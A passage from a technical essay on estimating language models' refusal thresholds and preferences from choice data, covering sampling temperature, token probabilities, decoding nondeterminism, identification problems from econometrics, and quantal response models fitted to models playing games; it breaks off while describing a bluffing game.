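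Asking a model to write down its choice probabilities is not a substitute for measuring them. When Sun and Zhang did this, the resulting demand curve differed markedly from the one based on the model's choices. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) used written probabilities to study how nine models distributed travellers among 300 airports, because reading token probabilities or sampling repeatedly was impractical at that scale. Its figures may therefore differ from the probabilities with which those models choose.

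When token probabilities are unavailable, averaging repeated answers removes sampling noise more slowly. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out what happens if researchers skip this step and use one answer from a model to predict how a person will respond. In a linear model, the noise shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

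$$R = \frac{V}{V + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/K}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the quantity of interest, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance from sampling, and $K$ is the number of answers in each average. If the two variances are equal, a single answer halves the estimated effect, while an average of ten answers reduces it by only 9%. In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise, Persson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.02 from single answers and 0.28 from averages of 200, against a true value of 0.30. More answers bring the average closer to the model's refusal rate at the temperature in use. Converting this rate into a score gap still requires the formula, and the formula can fail.

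### Several wordings of one answer

In the exact case, one token means refusal and one means compliance. Suppose instead that, at a temperature of 1, the model refuses with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "No", each with probability 0.2, and complies with "Sure", with probability 0.4. The refusal rate is 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, the three refusals have a combined weight of $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$ and "Sure" has a weight of 0.16, so the refusal rate falls to 43%. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers "Sure".

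So the temperature has changed which answer is more common, which is impossible with only two tokens. If $n$ refusal tokens have the same score and there is one compliance token, the log-odds of a refusal are

$$\log n + \frac{\beta(s-\tau)}{T}$$

where $\beta(s-\tau)$ is now the gap between a single refusal token and the compliance token. The temperature does not divide $\log n$, so the threshold moves to $\tau - (T/\beta)\log n$. In the series of chemical requests, with three refusal tokens, it is at severity 4 under greedy decoding, 3.5 at a temperature of 0.5, 3.1 at 1 and 2.2 at 2. The slope is still $\beta/T$. A researcher who checked only the slopes would find nothing wrong.

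Economists know a similar problem from transport. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, Luce's rule, applied to three equally attractive options, predicts that only a third of commuters will drive. This is wrong for commuters, because they do not care about the colour. The prediction is correct for a language model, because the program does draw among separate tokens. The error comes from treating several tokens as one option with one score.

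A researcher who has the full list of token probabilities at temperature 1 can avoid the error by converting each probability to temperature $T$ before adding up those of the refusal tokens. The conversion raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding up the refusal probabilities first would give the wrong rate at every temperature except 1.

Finding all the relevant tokens takes some care. In Sun and Zhang's data, GPT-4o usually put the brand name in bold and began it with the token "P", but 151 of the 16,000 answers continued directly from "I would choose" to the token "Pamp". Refusals are harder because a refusal and a compliant answer can start with the same token. An answer that begins with "I" may continue "can't help with that" or "can explain how this works", so the researcher has to look further into the text to tell them apart.

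### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write a long text of reasoning before they answer. The temperature then affects both the reasoning and the final choice:

$$P_T(\text{refuse}) = \sum_r P_T(r)\,\sigma\left(\frac{g_r}{T}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a reasoning text, $P_T(r)$ is its probability at temperature $T$, and $g_r$ is the gap between the scores of "refuse" and "comply" after that text. The refusal rate is therefore a mixture over all the reasoning texts the model might write.

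Suppose the model writes one of two texts before it answers a request about chemicals. One lists the dangers, and the other lists everyday uses. At a temperature of 1, the model lists the dangers 40% of the time, whatever the severity. After the dangers the refusal threshold is 2, after the everyday uses it is 6, and $\beta$ is 1.2 in both cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a single token decides which list the model writes. The overall threshold then depends on the temperature:

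| Temperature | Chance of listing the dangers | Overall threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 |

The overall curve is not logistic either. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal rate stays between 30% and 33% from severity 3.5 to 4.5, because the answer in that range depends almost entirely on which list the model wrote. A logistic curve fitted to these data would be too shallow, and multiplying its slope by 0.5 would not give 1.2.

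Treating each complete text as a single option does not fix the formula, because programs apply the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose that 40% of answers begin with "Sorry" and all continue in the same way, while 60% begin with "Sure" and continue in one of four equally likely ways. The five texts then have probabilities of 40%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 15%. If the temperature applied to complete texts, lowering it to 0.5 would raise the refusal rate to 64%. The rate actually falls to 31%, because "Sure" is the more likely first token. The two calculations agree only at a temperature of 1.

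Even a few words before the answer can change the answer's probabilities. Sun and Zhang tested several temperatures with Pampers at 31 cents. At temperatures above 1, the choices became more even, as the softmax predicts, and average model belief did too, though less so. Since temperature changes how tokens are drawn but not the reported probabilities, Sun and Zhang attribute the shift in model belief to the words before the brand name. They warn that model belief may not match the true choice shares at temperatures other than 1.

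Reading token probabilities may also save little work with reasoning models. If the reasoning ends with a clear decision to refuse, the next token will have a probability close to 1, and the researcher learns no more from that probability than from the answer. Nearly all of the noise is then in the reasoning, and only repeated runs can average it out. Sun and Zhang also mention that some services hide the reasoning, and that the pivot token is hard to identify when a model compares the options before choosing one. Asking for the answer first makes the pivot token easier to identify, but it can miss the points in the reasoning where the decision would have branched.

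### Tokens left out of the draw

Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A top-k setting keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. A top-p setting keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The program sets every other token's probability to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7 when sampling answers at random.

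Top-p sampling breaks the theory's interiority condition because it gives some tokens zero probability. With a top-p of 0.9, the model in the chemical series always refuses once the refusal probability reaches 90%. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal probability at severity 5 is 92%, so the observed refusal rate is 100%. The observed log-odds are then infinite, so multiplying them by the temperature no longer recovers the score gap. The threshold stays at 4, because a top-p of 0.9 keeps both tokens when their probabilities are equal.

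The threshold can move when a response can be worded in several ways. In the example with three refusal tokens at probability 0.2 each and one compliance token at 0.4, a top-k of 4 leaves the refusal rate at 60%. A top-k of 3 removes one refusal token and reduces the rate to 50%, and a top-k of 2 reduces it to 33%. A top-k of 1 is greedy decoding.

Even a mild top-p setting can exclude many possible long texts. A top-p of 0.99 may remove up to 1% of the probability at each token, which over 200 tokens could exclude texts with a combined probability of up to 87%. Most of the excluded texts may differ only trivially from ones that remain, so the effect on refusals could still be small, but nobody can calculate it from the settings alone.

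Software that reports token probabilities may cover only some of the tokens. OpenAI's interface gave Sun and Zhang probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position. That was enough for a choice between two brands of diapers, but it could miss rarer ways of beginning a refusal.

### Greedy decoding on a shared server

Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, but rounding errors can still change its answers. Willison (2025) quotes the conclusion of researchers at Thinking Machines Lab that this happens mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size, and that it affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. The usual explanation is that rounding errors combine with processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The researchers, whose work Hydari and Iqbal summarise, found this explanation incomplete because the calculation can give identical scores every time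 for the same batch of requests.

For one-token answers, the problem affects only requests very close to the threshold. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* compared 32,640 token predictions that a small Qwen model made singly and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, all with a gap of less than 0.05 between the two best scores. In the chemical series, this corresponds to requests within about 0.04 of the threshold, on a scale where near-certain compliance and near-certain refusal are several points apart.

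Longer answers are more likely to diverge because each token is another chance for a near tie. In the same paper's tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of greedy answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the texts diverged from there. For one reasoning model, the length of the answer to a single contest problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across the configurations.

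A single check can miss the effect of batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* also reports that scores for 512-token texts were the same in batches of 8, 16 and 32. For 256-token texts, the batch size changed the gap between the two best scores in more than half of the positions. A researcher who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that greedy decoding was perfectly reproducible.

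Near the threshold, sampling is more robust to rounding errors than greedy decoding. For a one-token answer, a rounding shift of 0.05 in the score gap can switch the greedy answer from "comply" to "refuse", but at a temperature of 1 it moves the refusal probability by only about one percentage point, much less than the sampling noise in a hundred answers. Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or combining greedy decoding with 32-bit numbers.

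### Settings that companies withhold

Researchers cannot set the temperature or read token probabilities for some of the strongest models available in late 2026. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature, top-p and token probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these settings are never available for those two models. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

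Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for those two models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the preceding version requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable.

The new Claude models also make it difficult to obtain a one-token answer. Researchers could once write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My choice is option", so that the next token had to be the choice. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes such a beginning. Its reasoning mode is always on, and in Anthropic's tests, telling it to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Claude Opus 5 has the same restrictions on sampling settings and on writing the beginning of the answer, but it lets users turn reasoning off at high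 effort or below.

When a company fixes the temperature, a researcher can still measure the refusal rate at that setting by sending a request many times to average out the sampling noise. But the researcher cannot find out whether the refusal threshold would stay the same at another temperature, or whether several wordings and different lines of reasoning would move it. Testing that requires a model the researcher can run on their own computer at any temperature, with 32-bit numbers, access to every token score and no tokens discarded.

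## What the data can and cannot separate

Suppose a researcher can read every token score a model produces. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses writing a poem over correcting a program 73% of the time, because the poem's score is higher by 1. Reading the scores directly removes the problem of sampling noise, but the researcher still does not know how much more the model values the poem, or whether it values the poem more at all, because several explanations fit the same 73%. Economists say that data identify a quantity if every explanation that fits the data gives that quantity the same value.

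### Strength and precision

In the logit formula, the precision $\lambda$ always multiplies the payoffs. If the poem is worth 2 units more than the program and the precision is 0.5, the log-odds are 1. If the poem is worth 4 units more and the precision is 0.25, the log-odds are also 1. Doubling all the payoffs and halving the precision changes nothing, because

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(2u_i) = \lambda u_i$$

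for every option in every question. More data will measure the product more accurately but will never split it. Experimenters who pay people in dollars avoid the problem because they know the payoffs and only have to estimate $\lambda$. Nobody knows what a poem is worth to a language model.

Knowing the temperature does not help. The temperature acts on token scores, and the precision equals $1/T$ only if the scores themselves are the payoffs. Suppose instead that training has produced scores proportional to some underlying value, with an unknown conversion factor $\kappa$. Then

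$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{\kappa\,(u_1-u_2)}{T}$$

Multiplying the log-odds by $T$ leaves $\kappa(u_1-u_2)$, the product of two unknowns, $\kappa$ and the utility difference. Repeating the experiment at other temperatures gives the same product, so it cannot separate them.

This matters most when researchers compare models. Suppose the log-odds of refusal, after correction for temperature, rise by 1.2 with each step of severity in one model and by 2.4 in another. The second model may give harm twice as much weight, or its training may have pushed its scores twice as far apart. For the same reason, a model that answers more consistently after further training has not necessarily acquired stronger preferences.

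Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, faced the scale problem when they tried to infer from people's choices in games how much a unit of some good was worth to them. If the outcomes differ only in the number of units $x$, the choices reveal $\lambda v$, where $v$ is the value of a unit. Chui and colleagues therefore added a money payment $m$ to each outcome, so that the log-odds became

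$$\lambda\,(v\,\Delta x + \Delta m)$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between two actions. The response to money gives $\lambda$, the response to units gives $\lambda v$, and dividing the second by the first gives $v$. Without the payments, the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten. Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, the thesis that accompanies the paper, reports these failed estimates for the model that was otherwise the most accurate.

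### Ratios survive

The value $v$ is an exchange rate, the amount of money worth as much as one unit of the good. The scale problem does not affect exchange rates because the unknown factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Suppose a model's log-odds of accepting a task fall by 0.3 for each extra page of work and rise by 0.1 for each extra dollar that goes to charity. Three extra dollars then offset one extra page, whatever $\lambda$ is. The exchange rates researchers have computed from language models' stated choices are of this kind.

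The data can also identify a refusal threshold, because it is a ratio. If the fitted line for the log-odds of refusal is $as + c$, where $s$ is severity, the threshold is $-c/a$, and multiplying $a$ and $c$ by the same unknown factor does not change it. Ratios of utility differences do not change either, so the data can show that the preference for the poem over the program is twice as strong as the preference for the program over a translation.

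A ratio does not show how much either quantity matters. Log-odds that changed by only 0.003 per page and 0.001 per dollar would also give three dollars a page, although such a model would be almost indifferent to both. The estimate would be very unreliable, because a small error in a denominator close to zero causes a large change in the ratio.

### Bias and preference

Thresholds survive a change of scale, but they do not survive response bias. Suppose a bias adds a constant $b$ to the score gap in favour of "refuse", whatever the request. The gap becomes

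$$\beta(s-\tau) + b = \beta\left(s - \left(\tau - \frac{b}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

This is the formula for an unbiased model whose threshold is lower by $b/\beta$. With $\beta = 1.2$, $\tau = 4$ and a bias of $b = 0.6$, the observed threshold is 3.5. An unbiased model with a true threshold of 3.5 would refuse each request in the series just as often.

Changing the temperature does not separate the two explanations, because the temperature divides the whole gap, including the bias. (It does expose the effect of having several wordings for a refusal.)

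The researcher has to change the question. Suppose the model chooses the poem 80% of the time when the poem comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If $d$ is the preference for the poem and $b$ is the bias towards the first option, both in log-odds, then

$$d + b = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad d - b = \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41$$

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives a preference of 0.49, and half their difference gives a bias of 0.90. Without the bias, the model would choose the poem 62% of the time. Averaging the two percentages gives 60%, which is close, but the error grows with the bias. With a bias of 3 and the same preference, the average would be 52%.

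If the first option is always called A and the second B, the bias combines a tendency towards the first position with a tendency towards the letter A. The calculation removes both without showing how large each one is. It assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders. Two percentages cannot test this assumption, because both are needed to find the two unknowns, the difference in value and the bias. Three tasks are enough to test it, because they give six percentages, one for each ordered pair, which the theory fits with only three unknowns (two differences in value and one bias).

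People have similar biases. Breitmoser (2021), in *Controlling for presentation effects in choice*, reanalysed experiments on dictator games, in which one person decides how to split money with another. The order and labels of the options could change the results so much that experiments seemed to contradict one another. A model that included both presentation effects and random errors made the estimated preferences consistent.

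Refusals are harder to deal with. A researcher can remove a bias towards the word "yes" by asking a model both whether it should decline a request and whether it should answer it, so that "yes" means refusal in one question and help in the other. But if the model leans towards refusing under both wordings, the lean is towards refusal itself, and swapping words cannot show whether it comes from caution or habit.

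### How to fit any behaviour

So far the disturbances have followed the logit formula, but Haile and colleagues made weaker assumptions about them. They proved that in any finite game, any choice probabilities that give every action some chance are a quantal response equilibrium for some set of disturbances with a mean of zero. These disturbances can be either independent or identically distributed. The theory rules out some choice probabilities only if it requires the disturbances to be both.

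The construction for two actions is short. Suppose refusing is worth 0 and complying is worth 1, and a researcher wants the theory to predict a refusal 90% of the time. Let the disturbance to complying be 0.25 or −0.25 with equal chances, and let the disturbance to refusing take the values in the first column of the table:

| Disturbance to refusing | Chance | Total for refusing | Total for complying | Choice |
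|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | refuse |
| −13.5 | 10% | −13.5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | comply |

The mean disturbance to refusing is $0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 \times 13.5 = 0$, as the theory requires. Refusing is the worse action, but it usually gets a boost just large enough to be chosen, and a rare, large penalty offsets these boosts. Changing the 90% to any other percentage, and adjusting the penalty to keep the mean at zero, produces that refusal rate instead.

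In the version with identical distributions, the disturbance to complying is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The disturbance to refusing is 2 higher, but if that would take it above 10, we subtract 20 to bring it back into the range. Both disturbances are then spread evenly over the same range. Refusing gets the extra 2 in 90% of cases, which outweighs its being worth 1 less.

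In a game, each player's expected payoffs are fixed once the other players' probabilities are known, so Haile and colleagues repeat the construction for each player in turn. They note that it also works for a single chooser, so it applies to most of the questions researchers ask language models. Researchers therefore cannot learn anything about the underlying payoffs from choices over a single set of options, because any payoffs would fit those choices.

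For a language model, the softmax fixes the distribution of the disturbances, and the payoffs are unknown. A single question is no more informative in this case. Haile and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Steven Berry that for any fixed distribution of disturbances, some set of payoffs reproduces whatever probabilities the researcher observes. If a model chooses among three tasks 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the logit formula fits perfectly with the logarithms of those shares as the payoffs. Because the formula would fit any other shares equally well, the fit is not evidence that the payoffs exist.

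Testing the theory requires several related questions and the assumption that the distribution of disturbances stays the same from one question to the next. Haile and colleagues describe a test that removes options from a list. Suppose a model chooses the poem over the program 80% of the time and over the translation equally often. Under that assumption, the program beats the poem in 20% of cases, and the translation beats it in at most another 20%. The model must therefore choose the poem at least 60% of the time when offered all three tasks. A rate of 50% would refute every random utility model with stable disturbances, including those outside the logit family.

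The assumption of stable disturbances can also fail. Haile and colleagues report that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected it in a 2002 study of auctions, and that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games.

### The reply and its limits

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accepted the theorem, then circulating as a working paper, and gave a similar construction. They responded by restricting the theory to regular response functions. In one game, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching, this restriction allows only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities. In their later introduction to the theory, Goeree and colleagues call the critique irrelevant in practice because almost everyone who applies the theory assumes independent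 and identically distributed disturbances. They add that the critique would apply equally to the logit models that economists use for individual decisions.

The 2005 paper also shows that monotonicity can fail without a contrived example. Three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed disturbances. The variance is 10 for the first option's disturbance and 0.01 for the other two. The chooser almost never takes the second option, because the third nearly always has a higher total, but sometimes takes the first, because its total varies so widely. Goeree and colleagues say that the first and third options each get about half the choices. The variances they give imply about 26% and 74%, but the chooser still takes the worst option far more often than the middle one.

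To exclude such cases, Goeree and colleagues require label independence, meaning that choice probabilities depend on the payoffs and not on the names of the actions. If options worth 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, each payoff must keep its probability when the researcher shuffles the payoffs among the names. Label independence holds if the disturbances are interchangeable, a slightly weaker requirement than being independent and identically distributed.

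For the draw of a single answer token, the standard assumption is exactly true, because the softmax has the logit form. But the assumption concerns disturbances to the scores, and the researcher wants to know about values. Some tokens have higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to the options they stand for, such as how common they are in text. If $c_j$ is this base score for token $j$, then

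$$z_j = \kappa u_j + c_j$$

When the base scores are unequal, the disturbances around the values have unequal means, which violates the theory's most basic condition. Goeree and colleagues remark in a footnote that without this condition, it would be trivial to fit any choice probability. Suppose a model answers "A" twice as often as "B" when the options are equally good. The base scores then differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the model will choose the option labeled A more than half the time even if its value adds less to its score than B's does, as long as the gap is less than 0.69.

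The researcher can estimate and remove the answer tokens' base scores by assuming that they stay the same when the options trade places. This is more defensible than assuming that all the base scores are equal, which would be unreasonable because the poem that drops from 80% to 40% when it moves to second place already violates label independence. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people choose worse options more often than better ones, but Breitmoser's reanalysis suggests that labels matter for people too.

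### Estimates checked against known values

Researchers rarely know the true preferences behind the choices they study, so they cannot check their estimates. Chui and colleagues got around this with an experiment in which people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played 24 games with three actions per player. Payoffs were random numbers from 0 to 100, and players earned two cents per point.

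The players saw only the payoffs. Afterwards, Chui and colleagues chose a value for a unit of an imaginary good and split each payoff into some number of units and a payment, which could be negative. For example, a payoff of 60 could be 2 units worth 20 each plus a payment of 20. They then tested whether several models could recover the chosen value per unit from the split payoffs and the players' choices. The players never had a preference about the good, so the "known" value is correct only if they cared about points in the way the payoffs imply. This method could use one set of choices to test any number of values.

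The table lists the average error as a percentage of the true value, over 25 random splits for each value:

| Model of the players | Value 5 | Value 10 | Value 20 | Value 40 | Value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 288% | 64% | 29% | 20% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 14% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| The same, with some players choosing purely at random | 827% | 204% | 37% | 13% | 10% |
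| The same, with some players following simple rules | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Limited steps of reasoning, with simple rules | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Simple rules only | 13% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

Quantal response equilibrium had an error of 10–14%, far lower than Nash equilibrium's but often about twice that of the same model with simple rules. The rules ignore what the other player is likely to do. A player might look for the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst case, the largest total for both players or the fairest division. Each rule is noisy, and the model also gives some weight to chance.

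The improvement is uneven. At a value of 80, the confidence intervals of quantal response equilibrium with and without the rules overlap, so neither is clearly better by the standard of Chui and colleagues. Treating part of the behaviour as the choices of random players discards whatever that part could have revealed about the value, because random choices contain no information about payoffs. Players who follow a simple rule do respond to payoffs, so a model that includes the rule can use their choices.

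Something similar could happen with a language model that follows a shortcut, such as refusing any request that names a poison. If a researcher treats such refusals as noise, the estimated threshold will be wrong even if sampling noise is negligible. The logit formula describes how sharply a model responds to values and does not describe such shortcuts.

### Preferences and irrationality

Chui and colleagues could add the right rules because earlier research had shown which rules people use. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer can infer without such knowledge. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer sees how the agent behaves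 in every possible situation and tries to infer the reward function and the planner.

Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits. The proof takes one line: for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also list three degenerate explanations that fit everything an agent does:

- The agent wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
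- It wants to do exactly what it does, and is perfectly rational.
- It wants to avoid exactly what it does, and is perfectly irrational.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few short instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the degenerate explanations, so these are among the simplest available. A sensible explanation needs far more detail. For example, an account of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite.

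These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language, and they argue that this explanation is complex without proving it. The argument about reversed signs is more secure, since two minus signs add little length to a program in any ordinary language.

The reversal extends the scale problem to negative numbers, because $\lambda u = (-\lambda)(-u)$. A model that refuses 92% of requests at severity 6 may prefer to refuse and usually act on that preference, or it may equally prefer to comply and usually act against it. Quantal response equilibrium excludes the second possibility by assuming that players choose better actions more often, but no refusal data could support that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they define what counts as approximately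 rational behaviour. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make identical predictions, evidence can never change their relative probability. This doesn't matter for predicting refusals, but someone who wants to satisfy the model's preferences would have to do opposite things under the two theories.

Treating token scores as payoffs comes very close to the second degenerate explanation, because anything the model does then counts as noisy but sensible maximisation of its own scores. The softmax is a known part of the planner, but it covers only the last step, from scores to tokens, and any earlier step from values to scores remains unknown.

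Even the swapped-order test relies on the normative assumption that a tendency to choose whichever option comes first cannot be a model's preference. Almost everyone would accept this, but the data do not establish it. It is harder to say whether a general tendency to refuse is a preference, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every refusal rate.

### Response times

Economists have found that response times can reduce the need for assumptions about noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the problem that choosing an option more than half the time does not prove a preference for it, because the noise may be lopsided, as in the example where a model refused 90% of the time although complying was worth more.

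Their solution uses the fact that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Experiments have found this when people choose between colours or gambles, and when they judge which of two numbers is larger. In the lopsided example, the rare choices to comply come from a difference of more than 14, while the common choices to refuse come from differences of 0.25 or 0.75, so a person with these disturbances would comply very quickly and refuse slowly. If the rarer choice is not unusually fast, the disturbances cannot be lopsided in this way.

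Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into an exact criterion. Suppose a person chooses $x$ with probability $p$, which is more than half, and otherwise chooses $y$. Let $F_x(t)$ be the share of the choices of $x$ that the person has made by time $t$, and $F_y(t)$ the same for $y$. If

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

then $x$ is worth at least as much as $y$, whatever the distribution of the noise. When $p$ is 60%, the fraction is 1.5. If the person has made 20% of the choices of $x$ within one second, they may have made at most 30% of the choices of $y$ by then. The method needs no exact formula for how speed depends on the difference in value, only that larger differences lead to faster choices.

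Response times may also help with bias. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use them to measure response bias in surveys so that researchers can correct for it.

A language model that answers with one token has no comparable response time. In the usual design, it does the same calculations whether the two highest scores are nearly tied or far apart, and a user's wait depends on the length of the text and how busy the server is. Response times are also less necessary here, because the sampling noise has a known, symmetric shape, and the token the model chooses more often is certain to have the higher score. Researchers could not use response times to tell whether the higher score reflects a value or a bias.

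Lopsided noise can arise when a model reasons before answering. Suppose 60% of its reasoning texts end with a score gap of 2 in favour of refusing, and 40% end with a gap of 6 in favour of complying. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 53% of the time, although the average gap favours complying by 1.2. A researcher who can read the scores will see this directly. If the company hides the scores but reports the number of reasoning tokens, that number might serve as a response time.

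This would work only if the model reasons for less time when its preference is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their criterion tolerates independent noise in response times, so random variation in length would not undermine the method, but systematic differences would. For example, a model might refuse in a few lines but need a long plan to help, however strong or weak its preference. The criterion could then indicate a preference for refusing that did not exist, only because complying took longer. Researchers could first test the idea on questions with a known answer, such as which of two sums is larger, and see whether the reasoning gets longer as the sums get closer.

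## Quantal response models fitted to language models playing games

Games should be the easiest setting for estimating a language model's precision, λ, because the researcher states the payoffs. If the model's utilities match those payoffs, only λ is unknown. Two teams have fitted quantal response models to language models on this basis, and one has since retracted many of its results.

### Precision and depth of reasoning

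Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models on 13 small games and collected 30 answers from each model in each game. Most prompts told the model to maximise the number it would get from a payoff table.

The theory they fitted, truncated quantal response equilibrium, drops the requirement that players' beliefs be correct. Each player instead reasons to a certain level. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. "Truncated" refers to these beliefs, which always stop below the player's own level. Deeper reasoners also choose more sharply, because a player at level $k$ has a precision of $\gamma k$. The overall probability of action $j$ is

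$$P(j) = \sum_k f_k\,\frac{e^{\gamma k U_j^{(k)}}}{\sum_a e^{\gamma k U_a^{(k)}}}$$

where $U_j^{(k)}$ is the payoff that a level-$k$ player expects from action $j$, and $f_k$ is the share of players at that level. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, so one number, the average depth, determines all of them.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the average depth is 1.5. Level-0 players defect half the time. Level-1 players expect that, so defecting is worth 3 to them and cooperating is worth 1.5, and they defect 82% of the time. Level-2 players expect 31% cooperation and defect 93% of the time. Over all levels, the defection rate is 81%. Each level depends only on the levels below it, so we can calculate the rates in order from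 level 0 without solving for a fixed point.

In a group of people, some may reason at level 0 and others at level 2. Jia and colleagues fitted the mixture of levels to repeated answers from a single model, which implies that the model reasons to a random depth each time it answers.

Jia and colleagues used average depth as their measure of strategic ability, and estimated $\gamma$ mainly so that noisy choices would not count as shallow reasoning. The top three models were OpenAI's o1, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had the greatest depth, or tied for it, in six, seven and five games respectively. They concluded that a larger model does not necessarily reason more deeply, and that longer written reasoning does not reliably lead to better decisions.

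The data often cannot separate depth from precision. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an average depth of 0.95 and an extremely high $\gamma$ also give a defection rate of 81%, because then only the level-0 players cooperate. Jia and colleagues fitted each game separately, so they had only one defection rate for this game, which is not enough to determine both parameters.

When $\gamma$ is zero, players at every level choose at random, so depth has no meaning. For the 16 main models, 79 of the 208 estimates of $\gamma$ are zero to three decimal places. GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 have a $\gamma$ of zero in 12 of the 13 games, where the fitted theory does no better than chance. The results still list depths between 0.17 and 1.49 for GLM-4 in those games.

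Two models' results also seem to be mixed up in the tables. In the basic cooperation game, DeepSeek-R1 has the same depth as o3-mini (3.55) but a $\gamma$ of zero, while DeepSeek-V3 has the same $\gamma$ (5) and likelihood as o3-mini. The same pattern appears in other games, so DeepSeek-R1's place among the leaders depends on which table is right.

Even a well-determined depth estimate may not measure how deeply a model reasons about the other player. Jia and colleagues read o1's reasoning and found that it nearly always chose the option with the best worst case. This is one of the simple rules in the experiment by Chui and colleagues, and it requires no view of how deeply the other player reasons. The theory still gave o1 an average depth of 4.7 in the basic competitive game, higher than any other model.

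Other researchers would give reasoning levels a larger role and noise a smaller one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that language models can reproduce human play only by reproducing people's mixture of levels, and that quantal response noise is not enough. *CHBench* (2025) fitted levels to models' play and found that fewer choices looked like level 0 when the models had a record of earlier rounds. An estimated level therefore depends partly on the experiment's design, as an estimated precision does.

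### A bluffing game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, analysed 1,855 games among seven models, all at a temperature of 1. They released their first results in March 2026, then checked them against the models' raw answers and published a corrected version.

In their bluffing game, each of two players receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold in advance and challenges any claim that reaches it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2. A game lasts ten rounds.

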